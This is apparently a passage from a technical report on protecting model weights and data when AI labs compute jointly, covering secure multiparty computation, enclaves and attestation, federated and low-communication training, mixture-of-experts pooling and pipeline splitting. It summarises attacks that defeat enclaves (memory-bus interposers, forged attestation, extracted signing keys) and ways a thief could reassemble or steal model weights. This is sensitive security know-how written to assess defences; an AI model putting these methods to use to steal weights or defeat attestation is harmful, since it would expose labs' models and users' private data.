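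Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* that most protocols for a dishonest majority have two parties, and most of those for an honest majority have three or four and tolerate one corrupt party. Most existing protocols therefore do not provide a three-server system that stays secure even if two servers collude. Their own protocol allows more parties and packs several secrets into each set of shares to reduce traffic, but packing reduces the number of corrupt servers it can tolerate. With eleven servers, it tolerates five corrupt ones without packing and three if it packs three secrets together. They tested it on image classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models.

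*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) says that running language models under cryptography takes hundreds of seconds per token, and uses enclaves instead. FuseFSS is much faster than that, but only with public weights, a trusted dealer and two servers that follow the protocol. Labs A and B and their regulator cannot accept all of those conditions.

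## Running the joint job in attested hardware

Labs A and B can also train and test their filter in an enclave, where the processor works on ordinary numbers instead of shares. On current servers, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also has an older system for protecting single programs, SGX, which it plans to phase out in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

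### From a secret in the chip to a released key

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Only the chip can produce signatures with this key, but anyone can check them with the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so outsiders can tell that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues call this the foundation of the enclave's root of trust. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it signs certificates with, all the other protections become doubtful.

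The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a separate, temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The cloud provider's hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can therefore read this memory only in encrypted form.

The chip also has to show what it is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The hashes go into a running record called a measurement. In a toy version, the record starts at 0, and for each layer the chip multiplies it by 31, adds the layer's hash and keeps the last three digits. If the layers' hashes are 12, 45 and 7, the record becomes 12, then 417, then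 934. If someone alters the middle layer and its hash becomes 46, the record ends at 965. Real hashes are long enough that nobody can find an altered layer that gives the same result.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab can release its weights only to an enclave. The procedure below combines this method with the checks that Trask and colleagues use.

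1. The lab encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key on a key server. It can store the encrypted weights on the cloud provider's disks.
2. The enclave starts and creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The key server sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key.
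5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares every measurement with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can read it.

Without the nonce, a cheat could replay a report that an honest machine signed a month ago.

### What a matching hash proves

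A matching measurement proves only that the enclave is running the same files as some reference copy. Those files are binaries built from the source code that people review. If the lab builds the program and a hospital reads the source, the hospital still cannot tell whether the lab, before building, added a few lines that copy out patient records.

With a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same binary. The hospital, or someone it trusts, can therefore build the program, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the chip's report. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the finished program. Where that is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopting a binary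 that a third party has built and others have checked. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that full reproducibility is not yet the norm. Developers often use a trusted build service instead, which adds another party to trust.

The measurement can also miss settings that change a program's behaviour, a problem the security company Trail of Bits stressed when it audited WhatsApp's enclave design. A measurement taken at launch may also reveal little about an operating system that an attacker takes over an hour later. And if the approved program has a bug, the chip will still attest to it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same limit for an AI system that scores research proposals. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered proposal,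 but not that the score was fair.

### From one customer to two users

An enclave can protect a customer from a cloud provider, and two users who distrust each other can also share one if both check it. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the signed report before sending their balances. In the system Trask and colleagues built, the party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

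Labs A and B could use a larger program of the same kind to run their five-line job. At the end, the program would split the filter's weights into two shares and encrypt one for each lab. With secret sharing, the labs could not find a practical system that stayed secure if two of three servers colluded. In an enclave, any number of users could collude without exposing another user's secrets, because none of them holds a piece of those secrets. Even if the regulator and lab A colluded, they could not read B's collection, a protection that line five does not require.

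### When the code is secret too

In the millionaires example, both parties can read the whole program. But an AI company's inference code and an evaluator's scoring code may be secret, so each side would have to approve the other's code without being able to read it.

Trask and colleagues propose a solution that relies on secret code being made of ordinary parts. A lab's inference code might be a long series of calls to the open-source library PyTorch that multiply matrices and add numbers. The order and sizes of these operations are secret, but the operations themselves are not. The lab therefore blacks out the sensitive lines and shows the evaluator the rest. Software in the enclave checks that the blacked-out lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network or write it where it might later leave the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring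 code in the same way, using a list that also excludes functions that could expose the model.

Commercial inference code often uses proprietary functions to gain speed, and Google could not remove them all in time for its Gemini pilot. A list of permitted functions also controls only the routes by which data can leave, not the content of the agreed output. If the lab receives the score, its hidden code could in principle alter some of the model's answers so that the score encodes part of a question. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), programs inside an enclave instead build and examine the proprietary code and certify its properties without disclosing it. The other side must then trust the examining program to find what a human reviewer would have looked for.

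### A lab's weights on a cloud provider's machines

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, designed their system for a lab that serves its model from rented machines. Their paper sets out principles and does not describe a running service. The two companies assume an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the host machine and the storage. The design can hide the weights from the cloud provider and customers, the customers' questions from the lab and cloud provider, or both.

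The program in the enclave is a generic loader with no secrets of its own, so everyone can inspect it. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key by the procedure above, decrypts a customer's question, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. The same loader can serve many models, so the parties don't have to review new code for each one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider, or anyone who takes over the lab's administrator account there, can change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A key server on the lab's own premises avoids this, but the lab must build a secure one and check attestation reports correctly. The lab can also run the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND effectively requires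 this for models that the most capable states might try to steal. Running the key server there is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

The lab also has to withdraw its approval of old software. If the key server still accepts the measurement of a version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, which will pass every check and obtain the key, and then use the flaw to get the weights out.

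### Speed and the choice of accelerator

A language model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs or other accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. With Nvidia's H100, software in the CPU's enclave can re-encrypt data before sending it to a second enclave on the GPU. Trask and colleagues tested Google's model using one H100 with a TDX virtual machine. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on a 2023 article by Nvidia rather than their own measurements.

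Even if the true overhead were several times higher, enclaves would be far faster than cryptography. At two bytes per weight, LLaMA-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB. An H100 reads about 3,000 GB per second from its memory, so one pass through the model takes roughly 5 milliseconds, and a 5% overhead adds a quarter of a millisecond. FuseFSS takes 10.6 seconds per pass, about two thousand times as long, even with public weights.

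The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the traffic between GPUs needs protection as well. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up 1,000 GB and needs at least thirteen 80 GB H100s. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* surveyed public documentation around the start of 2026 and found that only Nvidia's accelerators had enclaves of their own.

| Accelerator | Protection |
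|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | own enclave and attestation; access controls, not encryption, guard the GPU's memory; no support for large training runs |
| Nvidia Blackwell | also encrypts traffic between GPUs |
| AMD Instinct | no enclave of its own; an encrypted link connects it to an enclave on the CPU |
| Google TPU v7 | secure start-up, but no enclave |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | isolation and attestation by the server, but no enclave on the chip |

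Google's entry may be out of date, since Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that Google and Apple mention GPU and TPU enclaves in designs for their private AI services. As a fallback, the parties can extend a CPU enclave to an unprotected accelerator, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as "not airtight". For joint training, the gap in the H100 matters more than the overhead, because the gap pushes the parties towards Blackwell. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many H100 or Blackwell GPUs as their next milestone.

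### What the parties still have to trust

The chip's microcode and the firmware of its security processor are the lowest layers of the trusted computing base. Reproducible builds do not cover them because they are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues think two things limit the danger. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine should not be able to pass off old firmware as new, and a user can refuse old versions. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud provider cannot prepare a special version for one victim.

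*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists further assumptions. Users trust that AMD built no backdoor into its chips, keeps its root keys safe and distributes authentic certificates. They also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, that same company runs the hypervisor, so users rely on the technicians of a company whose software they don't trust.

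If the manufacturer and the cloud provider are separate companies with reputations to lose, it is reasonable to assume that they will not collude. But recent attacks suggest that the cloud provider may not need the manufacturer's help to get past the hardware's protections.

### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the method to the DDR5 memory in current servers. The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system, physical access to the hardware once, and equipment costing less than $1,000. According to an account in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack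 takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

TEE.fail broke confidentiality. It also broke attestation, because the researchers extracted signing keys, and someone with such a key can sign a report for any software. The main cause is that these chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Changing this would require new hardware, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

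In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that breaks the integrity of encrypted memory, using an interposer with parts costing $159. It works because the processor can't tell whether encrypted memory is up to date. The attacker again needs control of the machine's software and one short visit to the machine. On Intel's TDX, the team got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. In TDX's default mode, they also read another customer's protected memory. A stricter optional mode prevents that but not the forged attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

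The manufacturers did not dispute TEE.fail's findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In a statement on the earlier attacks, Intel had already said that its memory encryption does not protect against a physical attacker who alters or replays data.

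De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing should protect data even from the cloud provider, which physically holds the machines. They list people who could get the necessary access: technicians and contractors, someone who tampers with a server in transit, and authorities that can compel a company to let them in. *TEE Anchor* counters that well-guarded data centres make it difficult to reach the machines. Both points are sound, and together they describe a narrower guarantee than enclaves are known for. An enclave protects against a hacker or an administrator working remotely, but the parties rely on locks, cameras and staff vetting for protection against people who can reach the rack.

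*Attestable Audit* therefore recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud providers if they meet that condition. A lab that runs an evaluation in its own building does not meet it.

### Attacks by software alone

Other attacks need no physical access, and enclaves should withstand these. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that works every time and lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by a different method. *SKYFALL* recovers data that protected virtual machines leave behind in an AMD processor's cache.

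Manufacturers do repair flaws of this kind. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates from late 2025 for a flaw that resembles the one behind Fabricked, and the version numbers that users should demand in attestation reports. But a version check is reliable only if the chip's secrets stay secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which derive their signing keys from it. As the title suggests, anyone who has that secret can presumably make an insecure machine look up to date.

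The connection to the enclave can also be insecure. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). With all seven, a user could check a genuine server and still end up encrypting data for a malicious one, because users verify which software is running but not where. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its enclaves, so that users could check its signature as well as the manufacturer's.

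### Rival states and business partners

Some researchers hope that enclaves could help rival states check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Gloria Z examined the idea in an essay written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The essay does not necessarily express MIRI's views. A state keeps its chips in its own data centres, so it can take its time attacking them. It may also influence the manufacturer, and whoever controls the manufacturer's certification keys can produce valid reports without a chip. A state is also unlikely to rely on companies based in its rival's territory.

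Attestation also covers only the enclave that a state chooses to show. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The 100 hidden GPUs would together perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose new hardware for this situation. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second, open-source processor that monitors and encrypts everything going in and out. Tampering with the case would erase the chip's secrets, including the signing key. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Gloria Z also thinks the problems can be fixed and puts most hope in open chip designs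 that anyone can inspect.

Business partners face a weaker adversary, which Gloria Z describes as a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners commercially. Such an operator has customers, contracts and a reputation to lose. This is a good argument for a hospital that rents an enclave from a large cloud company, but it is less convincing for an AI company's most valuable weights. States may want to steal those weights, and a thief might well pay a technician to install a $159 device to get them. Gloria Z adds that companies gain little from defending their products against extreme adversaries, so commercial demand alone may not produce hardware that can withstand them.

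For labs A and B, the answer again depends on line five, which requires protection even if lab A and the cloud provider collude. An enclave provides this protection under the manufacturers' assumptions, but the cloud provider controls the software and can reach the memory slots, which is all the access DDRop requires. Lab B should therefore insist on a host with no stake in lab A's success, or treat the enclave as one safeguard among several.

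## Dividing a training run by data or by layers

Labs A and B could also train the filter without cryptography or enclaves by dividing the training run between their own machines. They could divide it by data, with each lab training its own copy of the filter, or by layers, with each lab running one part of it. People have already used both methods to train language models with billions of weights over the internet. Dividing by data lets each participant keep its data on its own machines, but every participant gets the whole model. Dividing by layers can prevent any participant from having the whole model, but the data then have to pass through other participants' machines.

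### Federated averaging

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced federated averaging in 2017. One round works like this:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every participant.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps.
3. Each participant sends back its new weights.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to participants with more data, and starts the next round.

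Suppose one weight starts at 2.0. A hospital with 300 scans moves it to 2.6, and a hospital with 100 scans moves it to 1.8. The new value is (300 × 2.6 + 100 × 1.8)/400 = 2.4. The coordinator does the same for every other weight.

In a data centre, machines that train on different data normally exchange gradients after every step, which requires very fast links. Federated averaging exchanges weights only after many steps, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

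### Low-communication training of language models

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, applies the same idea to language models. Each participant subtracts its weights at the end of the round from its weights at the start. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient because the participants average it and use it like a gradient to update the shared model. Subtracting the full average from the starting weights gives the average of the participants' final weights, as in federated averaging with equal shares. They can also take a smaller step, which sometimes helps late in training.

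Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest run of this kind, which produced a language model with 72 billion weights. Up to twenty participants at a time contributed to it, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. In every round, each participant does the following:

1. It starts from the shared weights and trains for 30 steps on its own portion of the data, which takes 20 minutes.
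2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient.
3. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of these to 2 bits.
4. It stores whatever it left out and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient.
5. It uploads the compressed version to online storage and downloads everyone else's.
6. It subtracts the average from the old weights, which gives everyone the same new model.

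The fourth step keeps small, persistent changes from getting lost. If a weight needs to change by 0.1 in every round, but 0.1 is too small to make the top 64, the change is stored and added to the next round's after a 5% decay. The stored amount grows from 0.1 to 0.195 and then 0.285, until it is large enough to send.

Each number a participant sends takes 14 bits: 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. The 64 numbers sent for each block therefore take 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The model fills about 17.6 million blocks, so each participant uploads about 2 GB per round. The full pseudo-gradient, at 32 bits per weight, would be 288 GB, or 146 times as much. Exchanging full gradients after each of the 30 steps would take 8,640 GB. For a filter with one billion weights, each lab would upload 27 MB per round with the same compression.

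Communication took 70 seconds per round on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of their time training. Lidin and colleagues give the bandwidth limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at that speed the 2 GB upload alone would take more than two minutes. The timing roughly fits if the limits were in megabytes, since uploading would then take 18 seconds and downloading nineteen other updates would take 75. To match this timing, a similar run would probably need links eight times as fast as the stated ones.

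Lidin and colleagues compare their model with two earlier models trained over the internet by separate operators, and with one that Meta trained in its own data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Participants | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 14 machines, approved in advance | 32.7 |
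| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | approved in advance | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | open to anyone; 17 per round on average, at least 70 in total | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | Meta alone | 65.6 |

Consilience, which communicates after every training step, scored no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU but lower on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. It does suggest that infrequent, heavily compressed communication doesn't necessarily ruin a large model, although LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023.

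In the basic method, everyone has to wait for the slowest participant. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. A central machine collects pieces of each participant's model as they become available and sends out merged pieces. If one participant stalls, the others carry on, and the stalled participant receives the updates it missed when it returns.

### Everyone gets the model

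In all these versions of DiLoCo, every participant holds a full copy of the weights, even if it splits that copy across its own GPUs. An organisation that leaves halfway through therefore keeps a half-trained model.

This suits the three hospitals, since each is supposed to get the tumour detector anyway. It doesn't suit a lab that wants to adapt a valuable model on a hospital's data, because the hospital would receive the model. It also breaks line three of labs A and B's specification, under which each lab gets only half of a split filter. The labs could relax that line, since neither contributes existing weights, but they would still have to consider how much their updates reveal about the requests.

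### Training experts separately

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to combine private datasets without keeping the participants synchronised for weeks. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, uses a mixture-of-experts architecture. Some of the model's layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a small component called the router determines which experts process each token.

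1. Someone trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy. Ai2's public model has 7 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. Each owner duplicates the public expert and trains the duplicate on its private data, together with that expert's entry in the router. The rest of the model stays frozen. In Ai2's test, each expert trained on 50 billion tokens.
3. Each owner hands over its expert and router entry.
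4. Whoever assembles the final model puts the experts side by side and stacks the router entries.

A router entry is a list of numbers that the model uses to score an expert for a given token. The model multiplies each number in the entry by the matching number in its internal representation of the token, then adds the results. If the representation is (3, 1) and the entries are (1, 1) for the public expert, (2, 0) for mathematics and (0, 2) for news, the scores are 4, 6 and 2. A model that uses two experts per token would pick the mathematics and public experts.

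The experts can work together, even though their owners trained them separately, because each one learned to work alongside the same frozen public model. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without it, the average score in a test with four datasets fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion weights in total. Its average score is 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. The abstract describes the improvement over the public model as 41%, but these averages give 24%, so the 41% must come from a different calculation. The largest gains were in subjects that the public data covered poorly, such as mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

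Keeping the data apart can reduce performance. In the test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 after optional tuning of the router on public text. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough to get through all the data.

An owner can later withdraw by having its expert and router entry removed, without anyone retraining the rest of the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else. No other expert has learned from the withdrawn data, so removal is much cleaner than trying to make an ordinary model forget it. The optional router tuning complicates this a little because it adjusts all the router entries together, using public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data. A strict withdrawal would presumably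 require repeating the tuning.

But the owner can control only the copies that others agree to change. Whoever assembles the model holds all the weights of each expert, about 4.3 billion, or roughly 9 GB at two bytes per weight. If that party keeps an old version, the owner has no technical way to stop it from using the expert.

The experts can also leak some of their training data. Shi and colleagues gave the mathematics expert the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 training documents and ten attempts to reproduce the rest. At least one attempt was almost exact for 1.6% of the documents, compared with 0.7% for the combined model and 0.1% for the public model, which had not been trained on them. A publisher might accept that risk, but a hospital could not. Shi and colleagues recommend extra protection during training for sensitive records.

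One team trained all the experts, using datasets that stood in for closed ones. The results therefore show that the experts can be joined, but do not yet show that competing organisations would agree on a public model, train to the same standard and hand over their work.

### Pipeline stages

If a participant does not receive the whole model, someone else must hold the rest. The simplest place to split the model is between layers. A pipeline stage is a consecutive block of layers that one participant holds and runs.

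During training, the first stage turns a piece of text into activations and passes them to the second, and so on until the last stage predicts the next token at each position and computes the error. The gradients then travel back through the stages, and each stage uses them to update its own weights, which never need to leave that stage.

The traffic can be heavy because every piece of text adds to it. In a model whose layers are 5,120 numbers wide, a text of 2,048 tokens produces 2,048 × 5,120 activations at each boundary. At four bytes each, that is 42 MB, and the gradients sent back add another 42 MB.

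*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reduces this traffic about a hundredfold by training the model to pass on signals that vary in only about 51 independent directions instead of 5,120. Pluralis Research, the company behind the paper, used the method in a public run that anyone with a suitable GPU could join. The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights in seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train it on 500 billion tokens. Each machine needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run continued because several machines held a copy of each stage.

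The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an ordinary data-centre run, and the model learned nearly as well as one trained centrally. Larger models should be easier to divide in this way. Doubling the layers' width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so each machine has more time to send its data. But the run was small by commercial standards; Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s.

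Pluralis could assemble the whole model, because it ran the first and last stages alone, had its own machines in the stages between them, and saved copies of the stages so that newcomers could catch up. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has all the weights, which is true of the other contributors. The run is good evidence that dividing a model by layers works across unreliable machines, but it does not show that several organisations can train a model that none of them has in full.

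### Pieces that stop fitting together

In an open network, a contributor could also collect the model piece by piece, for example by running the second stage for a day, leaving, and returning under another name to receive the third. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2025) proposes a defence in which neighbouring stages periodically change their weights in matching ways. The model as a whole behaves as before, but pieces collected before and after a change no longer fit together. Pluralis wants this so that a network can sell access to a model and share the revenue, which would be impossible if any contributor could take a full copy.

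The change uses a random matrix T and its inverse, the matrix that undoes it. The first stage multiplies its last matrix by T, which scrambles its output. The second stage multiplies its first matrix by the inverse, which unscrambles its input. Both stages then delete T.

In a toy model, the first stage ends with a two-by-two matrix and the second begins with one. Multiplying a pair of numbers by a matrix means multiplying the first row by the first number and the second row by the second number, then adding the results. The input is (1, 1). The first T has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a later T has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

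| | End of first stage | Start of second stage | Signal between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 3) |
| After the first change | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, −1), (2, 0) | (−3, 1) | (5, 3) |
| After the second change | (1, −2), (0, −1) | (2, 0), (−1, −1) | (1, −3) | (5, 3) |
| Old first stage, new second stage | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (−1, −1) | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |

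The result stays at (5, 3) as long as both stages have made the same changes. A thief who copied the first stage at the start and the second stage after both changes gets (−1, −3). To make the two copies work together, the thief needs the product of all the transforms applied between the two thefts, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In this example it only flips the sign of the second number, so it would be easy to guess, but in a model 2,048 numbers wide it has more than four million entries.

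A participant sees the transform it helps to apply, so it could match pieces that are only one change apart. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait for two changes before they receive a stage. The skip connections in transformers give further protection. They carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, so the transforms at the two ends of a stage have to be consistent with each other, and a thief can't repair the boundaries one at a time.

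Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. This prevents rounding errors from growing quickly.

### How well the transforms worked

For the tests on running a finished model, Long and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. After 10,000 transforms, perplexity had changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are more common in practice, errors eventually made the models unusable unless each machine also kept a more precise copy of its weights on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

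For the Llama model, a transform every 30 seconds increased response time by 3%, traffic by 0.1% and GPU memory use by 10%. A transform every 100 training steps increased training time by 1.6%. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, learned as well with orthogonal transforms as without them.

Training with these transforms needs a compatible optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The popular AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that a transform would need. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. The Pluralis-8B run used AdamW, so it probably did not test these transforms.

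They also measured what a thief could do with a complete set of pieces from different times. Before any repair, the stitched Llama model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Further training brought it down to 20 with about 60% of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and to 17 with about 80%.

Long and colleagues call this fraction the excludability ratio:

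excludability ratio = computing power the thief needs / computing power needed to train from scratch

A ratio of 1 means the stolen pieces are worthless, and a ratio near 0 means the thief effectively has the model. They think a ratio above 0.1 would probably put the model out of reach of an individual attacker. But if a model cost $50 million to train, a ratio of 0.6 would still save a large AI company $20 million. It is also unclear whether the ratio would stay at 0.6 for a model hundreds of times larger.

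A more direct attack could bring the ratio close to zero. If the same text passes through the model at two different times, the thief can compare the signals at a boundary and solve for the bridge matrix. In the toy example, the input (1, 1) gives the signals (1, 3) and (1, −3), and a second input would determine all four entries of the matrix. For a model that is 2,048 numbers wide, the thief needs at least 2,048 independent signals, which a few pages of text might supply.

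Long and colleagues consider repeated inputs very unlikely during training, because the system draws from a huge dataset and sends texts through its machines at random. The weights also change during training, which makes two passes of the same text harder to compare. But once the model is in use, a thief can become a customer and send the same text repeatedly, hoping that it passes through the right machines. An evaluator who reruns a fixed set of questions would also create repeats. Long and colleagues ran all their tests on single machines, so nobody has yet tried these attacks, or the defence, on a real network.

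### From a crowd to four labs

Long and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of collecting a complete, matching model as

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Here T is the number of transform steps (no longer the matrix), p is the share of all machines that the thief controls, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. The thief has to get every stage within three consecutive steps, because pieces from steps that close together can still be matched. Within three steps, it has about a 3pR chance of getting a given stage, and so about a (3pR)^S chance of getting all of them. The run contains T − 2 sets of three consecutive steps.

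With five copies of each of 16 stages and a million steps, a thief with 1% of the machines has a chance of about 7 in 100 million (3pR is 0.15). The chance rises steeply with p. With 4% of the machines, the approximation is no longer accurate, and the exact expression behind it gives a chance of about 98%.

If four labs each supply a quarter of the machines and each stage has four copies, 3pR is 3. A probability can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees no protection. If the system assigned stages at random, the exact expression would give each lab about a 60% chance of seeing all 16 stages in any three-step period.

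The labs know each other, so they can give each lab four fixed stages instead of assigning stages at random, and refuse to let anyone rejoin under another name. This prevents the attack the transforms were designed to stop, but not collusion. If all four labs copy their stages at the same moment, the transforms cancel out and they have the model. If three of them collude, they can keep their twelve stages fixed and train replacements for the other four. Long and colleagues mention this kind of attack but did not measure what it would require. With only two labs, each already has half the model and could try to train the other half without colluding.

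The transforms could still help against an outsider. A hacker who breaks into one lab in March and another in June would get pieces of the model that don't work together. This protection is useful and adds little overhead, but it is much narrower than the name "unextractable" suggests.

Division by layers also does little to keep the data private. The participant that runs the first stage has to receive the text itself. If lab A ran the first half of the filter, it could read every flagged request that B sent, which line five forbids. B could run its own copy of the first few layers and send only activations, but then both labs would hold those layers, and activations can reveal a good deal about the text that produced them. A model that nobody holds in full would also be hard to inspect or switch off, a danger that Long and colleagues acknowledge.

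### Splitting each matrix between two machines

A lab may want to use somebody else's hardware only to run its finished model. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Microsoft method called SLIP, which divides every weight matrix between a machine the lab trusts and one it does not. The trusted machine is meant to keep the most valuable part while the other does most of the computation.

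SLIP splits a matrix W into two matrices that add up to it, usually by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. The trusted machine keeps the most important patterns. The top 100 patterns of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix take up about 800,000 numbers, compared with 17 million for the whole matrix, so storing and using them takes little memory and computation.

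Suppose W has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 3). The trusted machine keeps the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the untrusted one gets the rest, (1, 0) and (0, 2). The activations are 3 and 1, and numbers wrap around at 101.

1. In advance, the trusted machine draws a random mask, say (50, 20), and multiplies it by the untrusted part of the matrix. This gives (50, 40).
2. It adds the mask to the activations and sends (53, 21).
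3. The untrusted machine multiplies this by its part and returns (53, 42).
4. The trusted machine subtracts (50, 40), which leaves (3, 2).
5. It multiplies the real activations by its own part, which gives (14, 7), and adds the two results to get (17, 9).

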